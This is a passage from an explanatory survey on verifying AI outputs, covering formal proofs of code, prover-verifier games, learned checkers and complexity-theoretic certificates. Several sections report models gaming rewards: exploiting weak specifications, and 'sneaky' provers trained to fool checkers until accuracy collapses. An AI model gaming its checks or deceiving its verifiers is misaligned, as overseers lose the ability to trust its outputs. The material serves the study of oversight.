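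Smaller models gained less at code generation. The success rate of the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 41.8% to 50.0%. Smaller models gained more at annotation repair, by 12 to 25 points against 9 for the largest model, but they had started much lower. The largest model's skills carried over to some extent to a language it had not trained on. Its success rate on a set of Rust problems for Verus rose from 17.2% to 36.6%. On DafnyBench, the trained model nearly matched Claude Opus 4.7 at code generation, where Claude solved 97.6% of the problems, but remained far behind at annotation repair, where Claude solved 95.4%.

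*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) takes 500 resolved issues from real Python projects and provides a formal specification for each fix. In one issue, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram because it had calculated the plot's limits from a simplified list of points. The specification requires the limits to contain every point and each limit to touch at least one. Without the second requirement, a program could pass by making every plot enormous.

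On SWE-Proof, the share of held-out problems with a verified program rose from 56.3% to 100%. The 56.3% may come from a smaller sample, because no whole number out of the 109 held-out problems gives that percentage, while 9 out of 16 does. The researchers also report whichever version of each model scored best on the held-out problems, which makes all of their results look slightly better than they would on fresh problems.

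A verified program for SWE-Proof is a separate model of the fix, written in the part of Python that Nagini can handle, so it does not fix the original software. In a further experiment, the AI model therefore had to submit both a verified program and a patch, which is a change to the project's code. The share of issues whose patch passed the project's hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. By then, 88.1% of the verified programs passed, so some proofs were valid even though the accompanying patch failed.

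The 100% is the share of small programs that satisfy a given specification on every input, whereas the 72.5% is the share of real patches that pass a limited set of tests. Training also rewarded patches for passing those tests, so the 72.5% can't be credited to the proofs alone. There is some evidence that the proofs helped, because patches improved steadily during training with the proof specialist, while without it the success rate went from 62.4% to 68.8% with no reliable trend. But the comparison uses only one run of each kind, and a single measurement has a standard error of about four points.

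### When the specification is too weak

Freezing the specification stops a model from tampering with it, but the model can still exploit any gaps in it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes training models on Dafny problems adapted from programming exercises. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the researcher found that models were often satisfying weak specifications without solving the intended problems. An integrity audit would not have caught this, because the specifications were unchanged. After the researcher removed the vulnerable problems and let the model respond to error messages over several turns, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This gain is smaller, but much more of it probably comes from solving the intended problems.

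### When the model writes the specification

Most users describe what they want in ordinary language, so someone has to turn the description into a formal specification. If the model writes the specification, there is no independent formal specification to check it against, and a proof shows only that the code meets the model's version. If the model misinterprets the request, the same error can appear in both the specification and the code, and the code can still provably satisfy the specification.

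Ma, Mikek and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving Claude Opus 4.8 different kinds of help with the 500 issues. The ranges cover Nagini and two verification methods based on Lean:

| Help given to the model | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with the model writing its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

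Writing a specification and proving code against it did not help the model, although it usually completed the proof. A correct specification raised the success rate by about ten points. Some of that gain came from showing where to make the fix, since specifications name the functions involved, but the location alone raised the rate by only about three points.

The model's own specifications were often incomplete. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model to write a specification from the issue alone, and three other AI agents tried to find faults in it. Only 56% of the specifications passed. The agents tested five properties:

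- The preconditions do not exclude inputs that the program should handle.
- Correct code can satisfy the specification.
- Incorrect code cannot satisfy it.
- Any assumptions about existing functions are true.
- The specification covers everything that the issue asks for.

The last property, which the researchers call *faithfulness*, failed in 42.5% of cases. In 13.1%, correct code could not satisfy the specification, and each of the other faults occurred in less than 4%. The model was therefore good at describing individual functions but often left some out. For example, if a fix requires changes to both saving and loading a file, a specification might describe saving perfectly but not mention loading, so the proof would be valid even though loading was still broken.

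Bad specifications also tended to go with failed fixes. When the model did not resolve an issue, 92.3% of its specifications failed the audit, compared with 50.5% when it did. This doesn't prove that bad specifications caused the failed fixes, since a hard issue makes both tasks harder. The 50.5% failure rate also means that a model can often fix a problem without specifying it properly.

Testing the code would not have been enough either. The researchers had AI agents search for inputs on which the unaided model's patches behaved differently from the official fix. When they counted only patches with no such difference, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 58.2%, so nearly a third of the patches that had passed the tests were suspect.

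### Checking a specification against code and intent

No program can prove that a formal specification matches an informal request, so Ma, Mikek and colleagues looked for inconsistencies between the issue, the code and the specification. They used these checks to build SWE-Proof, whose specifications were also written by a model.

Some of the checks are mechanical. The verifier must accept the corrected code and reject the original, faulty code. If it accepts both, the specification does not rule out the bug. The researchers also make small changes to the corrected code and require the verifier to reject most of the results. In the linear search, for example, one could start pos at the length of the array instead of at 0. The full specification rules this out. Without the last postcondition, the program would not need the invariant about earlier items, and with both removed, the verifier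 would accept the changed program.

Other checks use AI agents to look for flaws in the specification. Some agents search for an input on which the specification and the real software disagree, which would mean that the specification is wrong or too strict. Others try to write incorrect code that still verifies, which would mean that the specification is too weak. Running the verifier or the real software then shows whether a proposed counterexample is valid, so nobody has to trust the agents.

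The proofs also rely on assumptions about existing functions that the fix calls, because verifying them all would be too much work. The researchers test each assumption by running the real function on many inputs, and reject it if they find an exception. They also run the verified code, or a translation of it, alongside the real software on at least 100,000 inputs. These tests can find errors but can't rule them out, and the researchers consider the translation the weakest part of the process.

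Many of these checks require already having the correct fix. For a new bug, a model can still confirm that the faulty code fails its specification and that small changes to its own solution fail too. But it has no corrected version to compare with, so a specification that leaves out part of the request can pass both checks.

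## Can the checker itself be a trained model?

The checkers described so far are all programs that people wrote, but no such program exists for most requests to a language model. Nobody can write down exactly what makes an essay's argument valid or what a good summary must include. A *learned checker*, a model trained to tell good answers from bad ones, can read ordinary language and needs no formal specification. But it can also make mistakes that nobody predicted, and a prover trained to satisfy it earns reward for finding those mistakes.

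Researchers have tried to deal with this by searching for mistakes during training. Provers try to fool the checker, and the checker learns from the attempts that succeed.

### Who has to commit first

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) named this kind of training the *prover-verifier game* in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. The checker answers a yes-or-no question and earns reward for being right. A more capable prover sends the checker a message and earns reward whenever the checker answers "yes", even if the correct answer is "no". Both models therefore gain from a helpful message when the correct answer is "yes", but when it is "no", the prover gains only by misleading the checker.

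In one of their tasks, a 10 by 10 grid of red and blue squares contains a plus sign, and the checker has to decide whether the plus is blue. The checker can see only a small part of the grid, so the prover sends coordinates that suggest where to look. These coordinates work as a certificate because the prover can point to a blue plus if there is one, but otherwise can only point to a similar patch, which a good checker will reject.

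Whether the two models arrive at this arrangement depends on which one commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the checker then finds the best way to interpret its messages. Any difference between the messages for "yes" cases and "no" cases would let the checker spot the "no" cases, which lowers the prover's reward. So the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information, such as the same coordinates for every image. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the political tactic of spreading so much disinformation that nobody can tell what is true.

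If the checker commits first, it needs a rule that works whatever messages the prover then chooses. It can't simply trust the prover, but it could compare the message with the image. The two models are in equilibrium when neither can do better by changing its strategy. Anil and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, this happens exactly when the checker is sound and the prover can convince it of every true claim.

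The checker must also commit before it receives the particular question. Otherwise, when the answer is yes, it could adopt the rule "always output yes" and ignore the prover. If both models commit at the same time, a sound and complete pair is still an equilibrium, but there are also bad equilibria. In one, the checker ignores all messages, so the prover has no incentive to send useful ones.

### Why training needs an adversary

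As a comparison, Anil and colleagues tried the simpler approach of training a checker with a prover that only ever helps. They then froze each checker and trained the prover further to get a "yes" in every case. The checker that had trained with a helpful prover now accepted every false claim, because it had never needed to test the prover's messages. The checker that had trained with an adversary still rejected them all. It did almost as well when the researchers optimized the messages directly instead of training a prover to write them, scoring 0.99 on the plus-sign task.

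This is a much weaker kind of soundness than the divisor checker has, because these tests show only that two kinds of attack failed. Anil and colleagues point out that there may be hard-to-find false proofs that the checker would accept.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), extended the game to problems with many possible answers. The goal was to improve *legibility*, which is how reliably a person or weaker model can tell whether a written solution is correct by reading it.

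Their game has two provers. The *helpful* prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the checker, and the *sneaky* prover for incorrect ones that do. The checker scores each solution from 0 to 1. Each prover earns more for any solution that fits its role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it earns more for those the checker scores higher.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the checker commits first, and the provers can be any functions from problems to solutions, the three players are in equilibrium if and only if two conditions are met:

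- Completeness: the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the checker gives each of its solutions a score of 1.
- Soundness: the checker gives every incorrect solution a score of 0.

One direction of the proof is short. If both conditions are met, the checker makes no mistakes and the helpful prover already has the highest possible reward. The sneaky prover can't find an incorrect solution that scores above 0, so none of the three gains by changing strategy.

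For the other direction, suppose the players are in equilibrium, so none of them can gain by changing strategy. The checker then makes no mistakes on the solutions that the two provers currently give. If the helpful prover gave an incorrect solution to some problem, it could gain by switching to a correct one. If the checker gave some incorrect solution a score above 0, the sneaky prover could gain by switching to it, because its current solution to that problem is either incorrect with a score of 0 or correct, when its role is to give incorrect solutions. Neither can happen in equilibrium, so the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the checker gives every incorrect solution a score of 0.

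Real networks break several assumptions in this argument. The proof assumes that the checker can reach zero error, which may be impossible for a small model. It also assumes that a prover can change its solution to one problem without changing the others, but changing a network's parameters affects its answers to many problems at once. Language models also choose their words partly at random. Most importantly, the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training will reach one. Kirchner and colleagues expect to get close to a local equilibrium at best.

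### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues tested the idea on grade-school word problems, using models from the GPT-4 family. In each round, they first trained a small checker to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained a much larger prover against that checker with reinforcement learning. The same prover model played both the helpful and the sneaky role, depending on its prompt. The prover and checker started afresh each round, so only the checker's training examples carried over.

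The prover's reward depended on both the checker's score and an answer key. A solution that scored below average got −1. For a solution that scored above average, the reward was the difference between its score and the average, made negative if the final answer didn't suit the prover's role. The helpful prover therefore couldn't get a high reward for a persuasive but wrong solution.

The sneaky prover took longer to fool the checker in later rounds, and its mistakes became subtler. In an early round, its solution to a problem about leftover lemonade speculated about the seller's relatives. A later problem asked how much each of two flatmates would pay to paint 1,150 square feet, if a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The sneaky solution divided 1,150 by 400, got 3.25, rounded up to four gallons, and concluded that each would pay $100. Its only mistake was in the division.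 The correct result is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate pays $75.

The researchers tested whether solutions that are legible to a small model are also legible to people. They asked 75 people to judge solutions within 45 seconds each, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected almost 16,000 judgments. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the starting model's and correct far more often.

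This is evidence that training against a small checker can help people who read under a time limit, though it comes from only one set of easy problems with fairly standard solutions.

### Checker size and attacks

The method worked with checkers trained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a checker ten times smaller than the smallest of these, training became unstable. One prover, asked for the age of a girl's father, repeated phrases about "useful notations" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. With a checker as large as the prover, the solutions were often correct but hard to read, and the checker did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a checker similar to itself. But they tuned the training settings for only one checker size, so other settings might have worked.

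They also attacked the trained checkers with new provers that played only the sneaky role. They ran three attacks, each with a different reward, and counted the training steps each one needed to succeed. The number generally rose from round to round. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a checker a hundredth of the prover's size. A checker a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fourth round. These counts measure how much training an attack needs, and an attacker who trained for longer might still succeed.

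A checker can also learn a shortcut. If the two provers write in different styles, it can recognize the sneaky one by style without finding any mistakes. This happened with an alternative reward that prioritized a suitable answer over a convincing one. Throughout that training, even a very small classifier could tell which role had produced a solution. With the main reward, the classifier did little better than guessing by the last round, so the checker had to rely on something other than style.

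### Rewarding only what convinces

In a further experiment, Kirchner and colleagues gave the prover no role and no answer key, and used the checker's score as its only reward. This is the study's most direct test of optimizing for appearance, because the prover was rewarded only for looking right to the checker.

The prover learned to raise its score while its accuracy collapsed. The researchers stopped each round when fewer than 20% of the prover's training answers were correct, added correct and incorrect solutions from that round to the checker's training examples, and started another. In later rounds, accuracy generally took longer to collapse. Among checkers up to a hundredth of the prover's size, larger ones needed fewer rounds of training before a round ran all 8,000 steps without a collapse. This robustness only sometimes carried over to the other two attacks.

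The repair between rounds depended on the answer key to identify which convincing solutions were wrong. A developer who uses a learned checker because no answer key exists can't make the same repair.

The experiment did not show that this training makes solutions more legible to people. Human accuracy was about the same for solutions from three successive rounds, but the test was a pilot too weak to settle the question. It had only ten participants, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their accuracy. The finding that people had more trouble with the sneaky prover's later solutions comes only from this pilot, so it is uncertain too.

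Accuracy does not always collapse. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes an experiment in which a search proposed small programs and learned checkers scored them. As the search against a weak checker intensified, results leveled off, although the researchers had predicted they would get worse. With a stronger checker, results were still improving when the search ended. Searching among candidate programs probably puts less pressure on a checker than training a large model to exploit it.

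### The price of legibility

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover for correctness alone, using the answer key. It became their most accurate model, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People judged them less accurately and more slowly. The decline was steepest on problems the model could not solve reliably, where users most need to check its answers.

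*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the legible prover was less accurate, at about 60% against 80%. This loss of accuracy is called the *legibility tax*. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their experiment overstated the tax, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and the explanation for the reader. They suggested training one model to find answers and another to explain them.

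Kim and Lee did this. They trained a *solver* for correctness and then froze it. A *translator* learned to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small checker would accept, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator tried to get incorrect answers accepted. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
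| Kim and Lee's version of the earlier method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. But the 22.3% is not a fair measure of what Kirchner and colleagues achieved, because Kim and Lee used much weaker models and a different training algorithm, and they gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. They also suggest that the prover in the earlier method may have done badly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

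More importantly, they did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and one of their own examples gives reason to doubt it. The problem is to find how many books a library lends over two days if it lends 42 on the first and three times as many on the second. After eight rounds of training, the translator correctly gave 42 and 126 for the two days, then printed the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator printed the same two steps and the answer 126. The supporting text was therefore almost the same in both cases, and a reader would have to do the addition to know which answer was right.

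The translator also has to explain the solver's incorrect answers, which are 43% of the total here. Kim and Lee note in their proof that in those cases both translators are trying to get the checker to accept a wrong answer.

Evidence from other models suggests that more accurate models are often less legible, though not always. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models partial solutions by 12 reasoning models and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked second to last. Across about 84,000 solutions, accuracy had a weak negative correlation (−0.39) with usefulness to the weaker models. But Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate models and also ranked first for usefulness. The test used only correct solutions, so it measures how well a weaker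 model can follow good reasoning, not how well it can spot bad reasoning.

### Letting the checker ask questions

In the games so far, the prover sends one message and the checker decides. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, let the two exchange several messages. They also found that the equilibrium result of Anil and colleagues holds only under restrictions, such as a prover that never chooses its messages at random. Without these restrictions, a prover and checker can be in equilibrium without being sound, and vice versa.

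Hammond and Adam-Day restore the connection by judging the checker on its worst-case performance instead of its average. A checker that is wrong on one question in a million has an almost perfect average, but a prover can fool it every time that question comes up. Their theorem therefore matches the meaning of soundness better, but it is harder to use because nobody can test every possible input. In their experiments, they trained the models on average performance.

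In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini was the checker and the larger GPT-4o was the prover, and the task was to judge whether Python programs did what a written description required. Half of the programs had a subtle bug, typically made by changing about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the checkers that could question one or two provers were about 11% more accurate than a checker trained alone. Some of this advantage may have come from the training procedure, because the checker trained alone also improved greatly when the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the true answer during training.

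Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating these methods as a guarantee of safety. They also point out that the training produces a powerful model that is skilled at misleading others and might be able to mislead people.

### Answers grounded in documents

A related method trains a model to check whether a document supports an answer. Its models take their names from a type of interactive proof. *Arthur* answers questions, *Merlin* provides helpful evidence, and *Morgana* tries to mislead Arthur. Researchers first used the method to classify images. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies it to higher-level features. It measures how often Arthur misses the right category when Merlin picks the features, and how often Morgana can make Arthur choose a wrong one. If both rates are low, the features Merlin picks almost determine the category.

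*Bounding Hallucinations*, by Parcalabescu, describes a version for language models developed at Aleph Alpha. Suppose a buyer finds a defect and notifies the supplier by signed letter 15 working days later. The contract allows 10 working days and requires notice in writing. Merlin keeps the clause with the deadline, so Arthur should answer that the notice is too late. Morgana removes that clause and leaves the one about writing. A careless model would then answer that the notice is valid because it is in writing, but Arthur should say that the document does not settle the question.

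A program plays both Merlin and Morgana, so neither is a separate model. The program hides one sentence at a time and measures how much this lowers the probability that Arthur gives to the correct answer. It then keeps the most important sentences when playing Merlin and removes them when playing Morgana. It repeats this throughout training, so Morgana always targets the sentences Arthur currently relies on. Arthur can't tell which of the two prepared a document, so it earns full reward only by checking whether the evidence is there.

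In tests on five sets of questions, when the evidence was missing, Arthur's rate of wrong answers was up to 35 percentage points lower than that of a model that had only been told what to do, and 18 to 20 points lower than that of a model that had ordinary training.

Parcalabescu also derives a lower bound on how much information the answer takes from the document. If Arthur's combined error rate is e, the bound in bits is

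1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

H(e) is the uncertainty that remains about whether a given answer followed from the evidence. It rises quickly with the error rate e, so even a small error rate noticeably reduces the information left. An error rate of 5% leaves 0.71 bits of information, and 25% leaves only 0.19. Like an accuracy score, the bound describes the average answer and not any particular one, and it doesn't show that the document is correct.

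### Learned checkers for harder mathematics

Kirchner and colleagues used problems for children, while the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a checker for competition proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). Experts scored sample proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the checker learned to predict those scores and to list each proof's flaws. DeepSeek then used the checker's score as the main reward for a model that writes proofs.

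At first, the checker could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for an invented reason. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the reported flaws were real, and added its judgment to the checker's reward. The average quality of the checker's reports then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the meta-verifier itself. Confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, so the researchers used the two models to automate the labeling of new proofs. They ran the checker many times on each proof, had the meta-verifier check the reported flaws, and added the results to the checker's training data. This process replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training.

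Human experts graded the final proofs, so the results don't depend on the checker's ratings. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. This is strong evidence that training against a learned checker can produce correct answers, not just convincing ones. But the experts saw only the best proofs from a very large search, in which the model checked each candidate 64 times.

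The project did not replicate the earlier experiment, because it had no sneaky prover and did not measure whether people found the proofs easier to judge. The checker faced new proofs in each round, but they came from a model whose task was to write good ones, so it is unknown how the checker would do against a prover whose task was to deceive it.

### People as fallible checkers

A person who reads a model's solution is also a checker that can make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out what such a person can guarantee by making a series of small checks. Suppose a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and the person performs it correctly with probability at least c. The check as actually performed then passes a false claim with probability at most

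1 − c(1 − q).

If the person runs several checks and rejects the claim as soon as one fails, these bounds multiply. The person accepts once the product falls to a chosen limit, such as 5%. This limit holds however the model adapts its answers, as long as q and c are right for every check.

A conference schedule might have 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organizer picks a requirement at random and checks it. If the schedule violates only one requirement, a correct check misses the problem 99% of the time, so q is 0.99. If the organizer performs 90% of checks correctly, each check passes a bad schedule with probability at most 0.991, and it takes 332 passed checks to bring the product of these probabilities below 5%. Few people would do that many, and if every mistaken check could lead to a rejection, a good schedule would have almost no chance of being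 accepted.

Other problems suit people better. In an example about multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), a person who redoes the whole multiplication gets it right 93.8% of the time, so the risk of accepting a wrong product may be as high as 6.2%. Five quick random tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time, reduce this limit to 3.3%, and a correct product still passes all five at least 91% of the time. Several easy checks can therefore be safer than one thorough check. But the researchers assumed these reliability figures instead of testing people, and for most written arguments nobody knows the value of q.

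### What an acceptance is evidence of

An acceptance from a fallible checker raises the odds that an answer is right by a factor of

share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted.

For a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, the factor is infinite. For others, someone has to measure it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports tests in which one language model defended its answers and a second one questioned it. The second model had no special training as a checker. The table shows how often it accepted answers that the first model had not changed, on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and a harder collection called Humanity's Last Exam:

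| Questions | Prover and checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 14.9% | 4.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 36.9% | 2.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 32.1% | 0.8 |

On the science questions, 76% of Sonnet's first answers were right, compared with 94% of those that Haiku accepted. On the harder questions, the figures were 19% and 15%. That drop could be due to chance, but Haiku's acceptance gave no evidence there that an answer was right.

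The factor also depends on how the wrong answers arise. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to every science question, Haiku accepted 6% to 9% of them, compared with 14.9% of Sonnet's honest mistakes. This is probably because honest mistakes are concentrated on the hardest questions, where the checker is also least able to help.

A learned checker's acceptance is evidence only to the extent that someone has measured the checker's errors on similar questions with a similar prover. Training the prover further against the checker can invalidate that measurement. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for how convincing its solutions were to a checker that had learned to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. The checker eventually gave high scores even though the prover was wrong more than 80% of the time.

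## In which domains can an answer carry a cheap, independent check?

Nobody has to measure the error rate of a sound fixed checker, but such checkers exist only for some kinds of claim. The table covers nine domains, starting with those where certificates work best.

| Domain | Claim | Certificate | Cost of checking | What the user must assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search problems | A solution exists, or none does | The solution, or a proof that rules out every candidate | Tiny for a solution, sometimes years of processor time for a proof | The formula matches the question |
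| Optimization | No solution is better than this one | For linear problems, one number per constraint | A few sums | The constraints and the goal describe the real problem |
| Theorems | The statement follows from the axioms | A formal proof | Seconds to hundreds of processor hours | The statement means what the reader thinks |
| Programs | Every output meets the specification | A proof about the code | Milliseconds for small filters, unpredictable if a solver fills in the proof | The specification leaves nothing out |
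| Control systems | The machine never enters an unsafe state | A function that marks off a safe region, with a proof | Seconds for simple formulas, far more with many variables | The equations of motion fit the machine |
| Delegated computation | This program gave this output | Answers to random questions, or a cryptographic proof | Usually seconds | It was the right program to run |
| Engineering design | The design meets the target | The design itself | One calculation | The equations hold where people will use it |
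| Answers quoted from documents | The document contains this passage | The passage and its location | One text comparison | The document is genuine, correct and relevant |
| Forecasts, diagnoses, moral advice | This will happen, is the cause, or is right | None in general | – | – |

The assumptions get harder to check further down the table. A person can check how the Pythagorean triples problem was translated into clauses by reading the short program that did it. Reading code isn't enough to check whether a drone's equations of motion fit the drone, because that depends on wind, batteries and wear.

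### Short certificates for "yes" and for "no"

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, explains part of this pattern. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the input size *n*, such as n² or n³.

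*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a Hamiltonian path, a route through a network that visits every node exactly once. In a network with 1,000 nodes, the certificate is a list of 1,000 nodes in the order the route visits them. The checker confirms that no node repeats and that a link connects each node to the next.

*coNP* is the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate. Nobody knows of a short certificate showing that a network has no Hamiltonian path, which is a route that visits every node exactly once. The prover could go through every possible route, but 1,000 nodes can be ordered in about 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways. Unsatisfiable formulas pose the same difficulty, and some of their proofs fill petabytes. Nobody knows whether NP and coNP are the same class. If they differ, no proof format has short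 proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas.

This concerns the worst case, but a particular "no" may be easy to prove. If one node in the network has no links, no route can visit it, so the name of that node is a complete certificate.

### An optimum and its proof

Linear optimization problems have short certificates for both kinds of claim. Suppose a workshop makes x batches of one product and y of another, and wants as many batches as possible. The first product takes 1 hour and 3 kilograms of material per batch, and the second takes 2 hours and 1 kilogram. With 4 hours and 6 kilograms available, the problem is:

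maximize x + y, where x + 2y ≤ 4, 3x + y ≤ 6, and x and y are not negative.

A model answers x = 1.6 and y = 1.2, for a total of 2.8. The checker confirms that this plan uses exactly 4 hours and 6 kilograms, so a total of 2.8 is possible.

To prove that nothing does better, the model adds the multipliers 0.4 and 0.2. The checker multiplies the first constraint by 0.4 and the second by 0.2, then adds them:

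0.4(x + 2y) + 0.2(3x + y) ≤ 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 6.

The left side simplifies to x + y and the right side to 2.8, so every plan that satisfies the constraints makes at most 2.8 batches.

The checker must confirm that neither multiplier is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. It must also confirm that the coefficients of x and y in the combined left side are each at least 1. Larger coefficients are fine because x and y can't be negative.

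If the model wrongly claimed that x = 2 and y = 0 is the best plan, it could not give multipliers that prove x + y ≤ 2, because a total of 2.8 is possible. It could still give the multipliers 0.5 and 0.2, which prove a limit of 3.2. The user would know that the best total is between 2 and 3.2, which may be precise enough for a workshop. For any linear problem that has a best value, the duality theorem guarantees that some multipliers prove that exact value, so this kind of certificate is complete.

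The same multipliers can prove that a request is impossible. If a customer wants at least 3 batches, the sum above rules it out.

Checking takes little work. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the checking time is proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the constraints and the length of the numbers. The checker can use exact fractions, here 2/5 and 1/5, so rounding errors in the solver can't make it accept a false claim.

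If the workshop can make only whole batches, the best total is 2, and rounding 2.8 down proves it. One rounding step is enough here, but most problems with whole numbers require a solver to split the possibilities into many cases and round in each, so the proof can become as long as a SAT proof.

### Asking random questions

A checker can confirm more if it can ask the prover randomly chosen questions. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) illustrates this with two networks that a prover claims are different, meaning no relabeling of the nodes turns one into the other. Nobody knows of a short written certificate that works for every such claim.

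The checker secretly picks one of the two networks, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which network the shuffled copy came from. A sufficiently powerful prover can always tell if the networks differ in more than their labels. If they don't, the copy gives no clue, and any prover is right only half the time. A false claim that the networks differ therefore has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds.

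Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that two classes of problems are the same. *IP* is the class of problems for which a fast checker can confirm the right answer by asking random questions. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an enormous amount of time. This class includes every problem in NP and coNP, so a fast checker can become almost certain that a formula has no solution without reading a proof that could be petabytes long.

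The protocols turn logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. Suppose a cheating prover uses x + y instead. On true-or-false inputs, the two expressions differ only when x and y are both 1. But the checker can also try other numbers. At x = 3 and y = 5, the correct expression gives −7 and the false one gives 8. They agree only when x or y is zero, which almost never happens if the checker picks at random from a very large set of numbers. With a hundred variables, an error in one of the 2¹⁰⁰ true-or-false cases would be impractical to find by trying cases, but it changes the polynomial's value almost everywhere.

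The theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, which real provers don't have. Wang describes the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, which needs only modest computing power from both sides when the original computation is feasible. The prover writes the computation as layers of additions and multiplications. The checker starts from the claimed output and uses random questions to reduce a claim about each layer to a claim about the one before, until it reaches a claim about the input, which it can check directly. The checker's work depends mainly on the size of the input and the number of layers, so the protocol saves the most work on computations with many operations per layer and few layers.

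Czerner and colleagues built a practical system of this kind for model checking, which tests whether a design, such as a circuit, has a required property in every state it can reach. In their experiments, the checker took at most 3.6 seconds, while the prover could run for up to 15 minutes. The chance of accepting a wrong result was at most about one in four million. But their solver took on average almost six times as long as NuSMV, a standard tool that gives no certificate.

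An exchange of questions and answers convinces only the party that asked the questions, since an outsider can't tell whether they were random. Cryptographic proof systems instead compute the questions from the prover's own messages, which produces a file that anyone can check. The guarantee then also depends on the cryptography being secure.

Such proofs could let a customer confirm that a cloud company ran the model it charged for. The check would be quick, but producing the proof is slow. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the time at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and propose checking random samples of the computation instead. In either case, the customer learns which model produced the answer, but not whether the answer is correct. The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, but if the model computes 9, the proof will still pass.

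### Certificates for controllers

A controller is a program that operates a machine, such as a drone or a power plant. Simulations can follow only some of the paths the machine might take. Certificates for controllers replace claims about paths with conditions on individual states, which are lists of numbers such as position and speed.

A *Lyapunov function* proves that a system settles down. It is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. For example, if x shrinks at a rate equal to its size, x² is a Lyapunov function because it changes at a rate of −2x², which is negative unless x is zero.

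A *barrier certificate* is a function that proves a system stays safe. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) defines it as zero or positive in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. The definition also requires that the system can never move from a state where the function is zero or positive to one where it is negative.

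Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, had a language model propose both controllers and certificates. In one problem the state is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). The model proposed a controller and the function

B = 1 − x₁² − x₂²,

which is positive inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and negative outside it. Every starting state is inside the circle. The nearest unsafe state is about 1.83 from the origin, so every unsafe state is outside. What remains is to show that the system can't cross the circle outward. With the proposed controller, B changes on the circle at the rate

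2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (x₁²/5 − 7/5)x₁x₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

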